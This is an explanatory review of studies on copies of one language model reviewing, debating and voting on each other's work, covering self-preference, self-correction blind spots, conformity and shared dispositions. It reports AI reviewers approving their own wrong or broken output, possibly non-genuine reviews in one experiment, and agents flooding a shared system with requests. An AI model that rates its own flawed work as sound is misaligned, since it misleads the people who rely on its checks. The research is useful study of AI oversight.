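Self-preference could produce the same pattern, so Jin and colleagues ran a further test on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The researchers conclude that a general preference for one's own answers can't fully explain the effect. The evidence is fairly weak, since much of the difference came from Gemma-4, and for two of the six models the gap was slightly larger for right answers. The test is also hard to interpret, because a model that reads an image the same way twice will agree with its own answers, right or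 wrong, whether or not it prefers their style.

In another, more convincing experiment, they took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again in a fresh context. It gave the right answer only 8% of the time, and in 76% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. The model had not seen its first answer, so it could not have been favouring or defending it.

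Models were poor reviewers of their own answers. When they judged these answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones and about 84% of the right ones. They did worse when they first solved the problem without seeing the original answer and then compared the two. With this method they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% when they reviewed the answers directly.

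Jin and colleagues got better results by giving each copy a narrower job. One copy answers the question afresh. Another, which can't see the image, turns the disagreement between this answer and the one under review into a specific visual question, such as which side of the chest looks cloudier. A third copy answers that question without seeing either of the earlier answers, and a fourth decides which of them the observation supports, without knowing which one is under review. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to about 40%. But the copies also rejected more right answers, and their success rates on right and wrong answers still averaged only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

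Bad reviews can also lead a model to make its work worse when it revises. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of revision guided by the model's own verdicts. On each dataset, at most 6% of the initially wrong answers ended up right. With the narrower checks, accuracy stayed at about 41%.

These models are far weaker than the ones companies use to review code, and medical images seem to be especially hard. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on ordinary ones. The exact odds ratios therefore may not apply to other models or tasks. But the experiment would be easy to repeat with other models and tasks, since it needs only a set of wrong answers from several models and a reviewer that isn't told which model wrote each one.

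### Preferring one's own text

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own writing and favour it when judging answers. Early studies often could not separate this bias from good judgment, because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between the judge's score for its own answer and a "gold" score that stands in for the answer's real quality.

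Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified another problem. When a judge that got a mathematics problem wrong picks its own answer over another model's correct one, it may be biased, or it may still be unable to tell which is right. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the third model's 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference.

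Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty of this kind accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some self-preference remained after the correction, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers in both mathematics and general knowledge. Results were similar, though less precise, when the third model's wrong answer matched the judge's, so shared belief in the answer probably doesn't explain all of the remaining self-preference.

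This correction is not very reassuring for a team of copies, because a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still pick a wrong one.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor. They had ten recent models each choose 20 ideas for a story from a ready-made list of 200, and repeat the task until each had made thirty selections. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Each model had recognisable habits of selection, so it could have favoured its own.

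Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 did so by the largest margin, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two models that gave almost everything the same scores, self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

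Labels still affected the scores. Chae and colleagues next told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them.

Self-preference matters most when a judge chooses between different models' work. It may also extend to models that resemble the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that judges favour models that behave as they do. If every draft comes from a copy of the judge, a preference for the model's style gives no draft an advantage, but it could still make the judge too generous when it scores one draft against a fixed standard.

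### Standing by an earlier answer

Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often become less accurate when they try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or it may fail despite having that knowledge.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and the planted answer was 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when the 3 was in its own reply.

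Tsui measured the gap as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct errors in its own reply that it does correct in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The name is a little confusing, because a model with a blind spot for an error would miss it in both places.

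The likely cause is that, during the later stages of training, these models rarely saw a writer correct a mistake. The typical answer in their usual training examples contains no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction, while answers written by reasoning models contain dozens. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap, and that training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections closed 76%. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

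However, reasoning does not remove every effect of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix bugs in real software projects and then rate whether each fix was correct. The model gave its rating either in the conversation where it had written the code or in a fresh context that showed it the same code. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked.

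The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. This happened 99% of the time when the models rated the code in a fresh context. The rate fell to 92% when they gave the rating in a later message, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the code in the same message. The models overrated their broken code more than their working code, so the ratings became less useful for finding mistakes. In a related test on insecure code, allowing more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

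When Khullar and colleagues made another model's code look like the reviewer's own earlier message, the reviewer's ratings stayed about as accurate as in a fresh context. A company that tests its reviewer only on old code could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge code it has just written.

Simply telling a reviewer that it had written a piece of insecure code changed its ratings by less than about half a point out of 10. Khullar and colleagues consider this effect very weak, while Chae and colleagues present the effect of their labels as a bias that matters, though the two effects are similar in size relative to their scales. A developer can avoid both by not telling the reviewer who wrote the work.

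Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that seeing its own earlier answer, even a single letter, can make a model less likely to change it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no contrary advice.

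### A second copy or a different model

A copy reviews its own work more fairly in a fresh context, but a company that can pay for two reviews must decide who should do the second. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second copy with a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten talk scripts in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In the main comparison, reviewers had a fresh context and saw only the finished work. The experiment had ten conditions and 900 review sessions.

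One review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by another copy of Opus added only 8, for a total of 64 (42.7%). When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it added 29, for a total of 85 (56.7%).

The gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces of work for which every session succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than a copy of Opus. In Song's reanalysis of results from an older set of model answers with known errors, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by a different model made no detectable difference.

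A more serious problem is that the raw output of the 360 same-model sessions is missing. They ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which copied the results into files without keeping the original output. In one set of 30 sessions, Song found that 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the program that had written the files. Because those reviews may not be genuine, Song excluded the set, along with 14 failed sessions that used other models. The set of 30 was not part of the main comparison, but the same-model reviews that were can't be checked against raw output either.

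Scoring is also uncertain. A program decided whether each review had found an error, partly by matching keywords against Korean descriptions. In the first run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-context reviews in English, so it may not have received credit for some errors it found. The 42.7% and 56.7% are also the highest results for each type of pair. Across the available runs, pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7% of errors, and mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%. Mixed pairs still did better, but the experiment needs to be repeated with complete records before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

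Even the best mixed pair missed 65 errors. Models often miss planted errors, even when the reviewer and the writer aren't copies of the same model. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers, and two older models found only 12.1% of them. Telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

### What a fresh context achieves

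Song's experiment also compared reviews by Opus in a fresh context with reviews in the conversation that had produced the work. The fresh reviews scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that are planted errors. Reviews in the same conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the two kinds of review found largely the same errors. A second review in the same conversation, prompted by a request to look for anything Opus had missed, scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh review.

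These results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from a fresh context. This may be because the errors were planted, so Opus had no mistakes of its own from earlier in the conversation to defend. Khullar's models were rating code they had just written, and the bias was strongest for their own code.

In a new session, the author's comments and explanations can still mislead the reviewer if they come with the code, as they did in the Selenium review. The effect of hiding the original request is less certain. When Song hid it, the two Gemini models scored 2 to 3 points higher and GPT-5.4 scored about the same, but Song did not test whether the gains were more than chance.

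Using a fresh context takes little effort, and it clearly helps when a model can detect a mistake but still approves its own output. The near-perfect ratings in Khullar's experiment suggest that most of the broken fixes were mistakes the model could detect.

A fresh context helps much less with the mistakes that models make most naturally. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers, then showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. In Jin's study, models that answered medical questions again without seeing their first attempts corrected about 8% of their errors. The tasks and models differ too much for these figures to provide a general estimate, but both results suggest that most such errors come from the model's knowledge or its interpretation of the evidence, which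 a new conversation does not change.

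## Experiments in which copies discuss a question

When copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and discussion gives the others a chance to correct it. A copy that solved the problem can show its reasoning to those that did not, but the majority can also persuade that copy to abandon its correct answer.

Most experiments use a format called multi-agent debate, although the copies don't have to take opposing sides. Several copies first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After one or more rounds, a program takes the most common answer. Taking the most common of the first answers instead would require much less computation. To show that the discussion itself helped, an experiment therefore has to find that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers, as well as more accurate than a single copy.

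### Debate or an immediate vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared an immediate vote with a vote after debate, using five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. A single copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time on average, and an immediate vote among five copies raised this to 76.9%. When the copies debated first and each saw all the others' answers, the vote was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 62.0% for one copy, 72.4% for the immediate vote and 69.3% after two rounds. Debate did the most harm in simple arithmetic, where Qwen's immediate vote was right 99% of the time and its vote after five rounds 67%.

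Debate beat voting on some question sets, though the gains were small enough that they could be due to chance. Copies of Qwen got 85.7% of common-sense questions right after two rounds of debate, compared with 83.0% when they voted without debating. On medical questions, copies given roles such as doctor and psychologist got 84.2% right after debate and 82.4% by voting.

Debate looks much better compared with a single copy than with an immediate vote among copies. On school mathematics, the larger Qwen2.5-32B was right 75.7% of the time alone, 94.0% after two rounds of debate, and 94.3% when the copies voted without debating.

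### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change how accurate each copy is on average. In their model, a copy holds a number α_k for each possible answer k, and gives that answer with probability

α_k / (sum of all the α's).

When it reads the others' answers, it adds 1 to α_k for every copy that gave answer k, counting its own.

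Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. If each copy then adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it, the expected weights are 6 and 4, which still give a 60% chance. A copy's chance rises to 80% if all five are right and falls to 30% if all five are wrong, but over many questions the rises and falls cancel. This makes the chance of being right a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

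The exchange even makes the final vote slightly less accurate. With these numbers, the majority of five copies is right 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately and 66.7% of the time if they vote after one exchange. The copies have all learned from the same five answers, so a chance run of right or wrong answers among those five now affects every copy. In Choi's experiments, too, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly the same from round to round.

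The proof assumes that the answers a copy reads are, on average, as reliable as its own, which is true when copies start out alike and all see each other's answers. Its more doubtful assumption is that copies only count answers, so an answer backed by a sound argument has no more influence than a lucky guess.

In this model, a copy's chance of giving an answer is also strictly proportional to that answer's support among the copies. A real copy might turn 60% support for an answer into a 90% chance of giving it. Discussion would then strengthen whichever answer started ahead, improving accuracy on questions that most copies get right and lowering it on the rest. Voting has the same effect, so debate would still have no advantage over it.

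To do better than a vote, copies must recognise right answers more reliably than they produce them. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this skill would help by using the answer key to stop copies from changing correct answers. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. They also tried making each copy keep any answer that matched the majority, which requires no answer key. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the immediate vote. The rule made copies more conformist but improved the debates, presumably because some copies had been abandoning a correct majority in ordinary debate.

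### Debate or a second try alone

Copies in a debate see one another's answers and also get a second look at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effects of the two by comparing debate with self-correction. Teams of ten copies of one model answered once and then revised twice. In debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote.

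The mathematics problems were school exercises with unusually large numbers. The science questions were multiple-choice and covered physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Model and test | Debate right | Self-correction right | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Tokens used by debate, relative to self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
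| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 3.4 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 2.2 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 2.8 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, science | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 2.2 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 2.7 times |

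Debate never did better than self-correction and always used at least twice as much compute, mostly because every copy had to read the responses of nine others. The differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to conformity. Agreement among Llama's copies on the mathematics problems rose from 47% when they worked alone to 68% when they debated, but accuracy did not improve. In Qwen, most of the effect appeared even when each copy saw only two others instead of nine.

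Ministral's copies can't simply have been following the majority when their accuracy in mathematics collapsed. They abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they agreed with each other less in debate (42%) than alone (55%). The copies seem to have been confused, because their accuracy also fell well below its level in self-correction, to 31%, when Bertalanič and Fortuna gave them reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen was more accurate in mathematics after reading about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading other copies' work on the problem it was solving.

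One of the study's measures overstates how much knowledge the debates lost. At least one copy of Llama had the right answer on 69% of the science questions, while the team's vote was right on only 45%. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the gap as correct reasoning that the team discarded. But some of those right answers could have been lucky guesses, since at least one of ten copies guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time.

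### Discussing the same evidence

These models are small, and stronger ones might argue better. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat on judging whether a text supported a claim. One copy played a sceptic, another an advocate for the claim and the third an expert in the subject. They judged separately, read each other's arguments and judged again, which took six model calls per claim.

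Ji compared the panel with a single copy of GPT-5 mini on six datasets. The panel was 8.5 percentage points more accurate on subtly edited Wikipedia claims and 2 points more accurate on claims with four parts, but 4.4 points less accurate on scientific claims. The differences on the other three datasets were inconclusive. Because GPT-5 mini was a different model from the one used in the panel, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, the panel was slightly less accurate than the single judge on the Wikipedia claims.

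For the same reason, the study can't show how often discussion made copies abandon right answers. The panel's disagreement with the single judge was no sign that the panel was right. When their verdicts differed, the panel was correct 54% of the time on one dataset, 50% on another and 30% on a third.

The panel's second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. On a measure of difference in meaning, where a repetition scores 0, the typical second-round argument scored 0.07. The copies had all read the same text, so they had no new facts to offer each other. When they were at least 90% confident, they were right only about 58% of the time. Ji also tried seven rewritten sets of prompts, and the panel failed on the same 49 of 120 claims under every set.

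Even so, discussion seems to have helped in the one comparison that kept the model the same. On one dataset, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when copies could read the earlier round and 78.8% when Ji hid it. A copy may overlook a detail in a text and then find it in another copy's argument. This could correct a careless mistake, but not one that all three copies make.

### When each copy knows something different

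Discussion should help most when the copies have different information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, using the hidden-profile design that psychologists use on people.

In one task, four copies of GPT-4.1 play community leaders who must choose where to send villagers before a disaster. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill, while East Town and West City are ready with supplies or shelter. Each copy also knows one fact that the others don't. Together, these facts show that a dam is about to flood the bridge to West City and that a fire has blocked the tunnel to East Town. North Hill, which has walking trails, is the only safe choice.

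Across three versions of this task, with the facts divided among four copies, only 1% of the copies chose correctly before the discussion, and 20% did so after fifteen rounds. A single copy with all the facts was right 43% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of people. Their accuracy was 20% before the discussion and 16% after it, a difference that could be chance. The copies improved more than the people did and ended up about as accurate. In the version where North Hill was the right answer, though, only 3% of copies chose it after the discussion, a smaller share than among the people. Li and colleagues suspect the copies avoided North Hill because of a reminder that children and the elderly might need help walking.

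The tests covered nine tasks and six models, and each group consisted of copies of one model. Discussion raised accuracy in 41% of the 54 combinations of task and model. In one task, GPT-4.1 was right every time when it had all the facts, but when the facts were divided among the copies in a group, only 3% of the copies were right after discussion.

The copies didn't know that they held different facts, so they had little reason to ask what the others knew. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a team whose developer tells each copy to list everything it has read. A developer could also give every copy all the documents.

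When Li and colleagues gave all four copies every fact, discussion raised their accuracy from 43% to 69%. This is the most encouraging result for debate in these studies, and it contradicts the urn-like model of Choi and colleagues, which predicts no change. The copies may have persuaded each other with good reasons. They may also have followed whichever answer was most popular, in which case a vote before the discussion would have achieved much of the gain, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

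Of the copies prompted to cooperate and aim for consensus during discussion, 18% ended up with the right answer, compared with 34% of those prompted to reject all agreement and oppose every claim. But no majority in the hostile groups ever settled on the right answer, so deciding by majority vote would always have failed there.

### Replaying human discussions with copies

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared copies with people more directly. The task was a famous logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the cards showing vowels and odd numbers, but most people choose something else.

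Shao took 100 recorded group discussions of the puzzle and replaced each participant with a copy of a DeepSeek model. Every copy started with the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion. The groups used either the model's chat mode or its reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem at length before responding.

The groups' rates of agreement were hard to compare because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the copies almost always did. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups ended in complete agreement, depending on how silent members are counted. Shao's fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51% of the human groups agreed completely, compared with 85% of the chat groups and 96% of the reasoning groups.

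Shao also did a second run in which the copies couldn't see each other's messages, to test whether the discussion had caused them to agree. The table gives the share of all 100 groups that ended up unanimous.

| Mode | Other copies' messages | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
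| Reasoning | visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement came from discussion, which added about as many wrong agreements as right ones. In reasoning mode, the copies mostly agreed without hearing from each other, because each solved the puzzle and dropped its starting answer.

The reasoning groups did worse when Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". They still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of all the groups now agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't repeat the hidden-message test on this version, so it's unclear whether these copies misled each other or all made the same mistake separately.

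Copies don't always agree too readily. In a small trial with five groups, Shao had copies replay a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The copies held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students had.

### The majority force

In all these experiments, a copy might have good reason to think the majority is right. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that reason in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* by giving the copies a choice with no right answer.

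Each group was made up of copies of one model, and each copy started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. A program then picked one copy at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices and asked it to choose again. The copies were not told to agree, and Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that they had no memory of earlier turns.

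Most models tended to choose the more popular option. Let m be the first option's lead, meaning the number of copies that favour it minus the number that favour the other, divided by the size of the group. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a standard function that climbs from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The single parameter β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes leaned against a small majority.

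Suppose 75 of 100 copies favour the first option, so that m is 0.5. If β is 0, the next copy is equally likely to choose either option. It joins the majority 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. The majority's lead will tend to shrink at 73%, which is slightly below its current 75% support, and will grow at 95%. The threshold is β = 1, below which a group stays split.

Above that line, one option takes the lead, but complete agreement requires a stronger force. In a group that already agrees, each copy still switches to the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so if each of N copies chooses once, about N × e^(−2β) will switch. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from physics, where an identical formula describes how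 atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours.

The formula can also be rewritten as 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm)), which is the rule a language model uses to sample between two tokens at a temperature of 1 when their scores differ by 2βm. Under this law, the model's preference for the popular option, measured as the difference in scores, grows in proportion to that option's lead.

In groups of 50 copies, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop agreeing in any reasonable time above about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size they tried. These models are now old, but the more capable ones followed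 the majority more strongly, so there is no reason to expect the tendency to have faded.

Following the majority does no harm when either option will do, and it can help a team settle on something like a file format. But the same researchers have since found that models also follow the majority in tasks with a right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they adapted Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines. Models that were always right alone began giving the wrong answer when the prompt said that other participants had chosen it. They did so more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". The other participants existed only in the prompt, so this experiment tested single copies rather than groups.

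Agents that follow the majority don't always reach agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents running Mistral Large sometimes got stuck without agreeing on a colour when each could see only its neighbours. The network stayed divided because nearly every agent already matched the majority of its neighbours.

### Is this groupthink?

*GILCID* reports that groups of language-model agents show human-like groupthink. Its framework of five measures also covers pressure to conform, the tendency of groups to become more extreme than their members were, and the "spiral of silence", in which people with unpopular views stop voicing them. Interaction shifted both the groups' decisions and the positions that members expressed. The results depended on the type of task, the size of the group and authority within it.

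The copies' behavior does outwardly resemble groupthink. Copies in Shao's chat groups unanimously agreed on wrong answers that they would rarely have reached separately. Ji's panels were confident even though they were often wrong. Li's copies did worse individually when prompted to seek consensus, much as Janis would have predicted.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform more to a wrong majority from their own group than to one from another group. This fits Robert Baron's broader account of groupthink, in which even slight identification with the group matters.

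But Janis defined groupthink by a motive, the striving for unanimity, and none of these experiments has shown that copies have this motive. The pattern can easily appear without it, as a test of the spiral of silence shows. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. Every agent in a population ran on the same model. Some populations saw the average of the earlier ratings, some had a different fictional personality for each agent, and some had both or neither.

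Agents given neither a personality nor the average rating all gave positive ratings. When they had only personalities, their opinions stayed varied. When they had only the average, whichever opinion came first persisted. When they had both, a small early lead grew until the minority had almost vanished, as the spiral of silence theory predicts for people.

According to the theory, people keep quiet because they fear isolation. These agents had no group to fear, because the prompt gave them a "movie average rating" without mentioning other agents. They also couldn't stay silent, because each had to give a rating. They were behaving like someone who checks a film's score before deciding what to think of it. Zhong and colleagues agree that the effect doesn't require emotion, and attribute it to the models' built-in biases and the ratings they saw.

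The other experiments also have ordinary explanations. A copy may treat the majority's answer as evidence, which would explain why "scientists" had more influence than "kids". It may also continue a pattern in its prompt, as models did when researchers planted wrong answers in their conversations. That would explain why copies follow a majority even when the options are meaningless and the majority's choice provides no evidence.

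"Conformity" is therefore the better word for now, because it describes what the copies do without implying a cause. Further experiments could show whether "groupthink" is justified.

A researcher could test for social influence by changing only the stated source of the majority's answers, telling some copies that the answers came from teammates, others that they came from a document, and others that they came from coin tosses. A copy that only weighs evidence should ignore the coin tosses, while one that only continues patterns should follow all three sources about equally. If teammates had more influence than an equally reliable document, that would suggest a social effect. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how strictly agents judge their peers' work with how strictly they judge the same kind of work from outside. They also recommend counting how often agents criticise a proposal when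 alone and when in a group.

Another test is to save a copy's conversation after a discussion and ask privately for its answer again, telling it that the other copies will never see the reply. If the copy returns to the right answer, it was going along with the group while holding a different view, as some of Kennedy's advisers did. "Groupthink" would then be a fair description, and a developer could use a secret ballot to recover many of the correct answers lost in the discussion. If the copy repeats the group's mistake, a secret ballot will not help, and the developer will need the answers the copies gave before they talked.

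## Experiments on shared values and preferences

A secret ballot can reveal an objection that a copy is holding back, but sometimes no copy objects. Suppose a copy writes an advertisement for a savings account and leaves out the monthly fee. A second copy checks the advertisement against the full terms and notices that the fee is missing, but approves it anyway because it would have left the fee out too.

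The reviewer has the facts right, so more evidence won't change its verdict. An outside check doesn't help much either, because a script can search every advertisement for the fee only after someone has decided that advertisements must mention it.

### Dispositions that every copy has

A second copy is most useful for catching behaviour that only a few copies would show. Suppose that copies approve whatever they would have done themselves and object to everything else. If 2% of copies would leave the fee out of an advertisement, the chance that one copy leaves it out and a second approves is only 0.04% (0.02²). If 98% would leave it out, the chance is 96%.

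Tests before release, by contrast, catch common behaviors more reliably than rare ones. A developer who runs 1,000 trials has about a 10% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 trials, but will almost certainly see one that occurs 98% of the time. The hardest disposition to catch is therefore one that nearly every copy has, in a situation nobody thought to test.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly treats the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Askell and colleagues explain that many people send Claude much the same message, and they suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending a message before answering it.

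Copies may not always approve of actions they would have taken themselves, though. A copy told to sell accounts might not mention the fee, while a copy told to protect customers might object to the omission. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the model takes an action separately from how often it objects when it sees that action taken.

Copies in similar situations act very much alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.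 Frequent requests are sensible for one agent, but they became harmful because all the agents made them.

### Preferences that form within a group

A group of copies can also settle on a preference that no copy had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed this with the naming game, in which two players each choose a name without knowing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

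In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and chose from ten letters. Each copy remembered its last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. For all four models tested, the copies still settled on a single letter, and for three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round.

The letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With no memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one encounter, it almost always repeated its letter if that letter had matched its partner's, and switched if it had not. This behaviour still favoured neither letter.

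The bias appeared at the third encounter. Copies that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while copies that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, copies chose M in 56% of third encounters and Q in 44%. They then matched on M more often, which led them to repeat it, and M's advantage grew.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held its convention by adding copies that always played the other letter. The newcomers had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change the convention, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 copies abandoned the weaker letter without any newcomers.

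The same researchers and a fourth colleague then studied the effect of group size (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, *PNAS*, August 2026). They used four models: Alibaba's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Every population consisted of copies of one model. The copies chose between two words, using eleven pairs with social meanings, such as "man" and "woman" or "Black" and "White".

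Running thousands of copies directly would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five encounters, a copy's memory can be in only 1,365 states, including empty. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, and the simulated copies chose with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

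In groups of 24, interaction changed the copies' individual leanings in three ways.

- **Amplified:** Copies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
- **Created:** Copies with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** Copies that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" formed groups that mostly settled on "gay".

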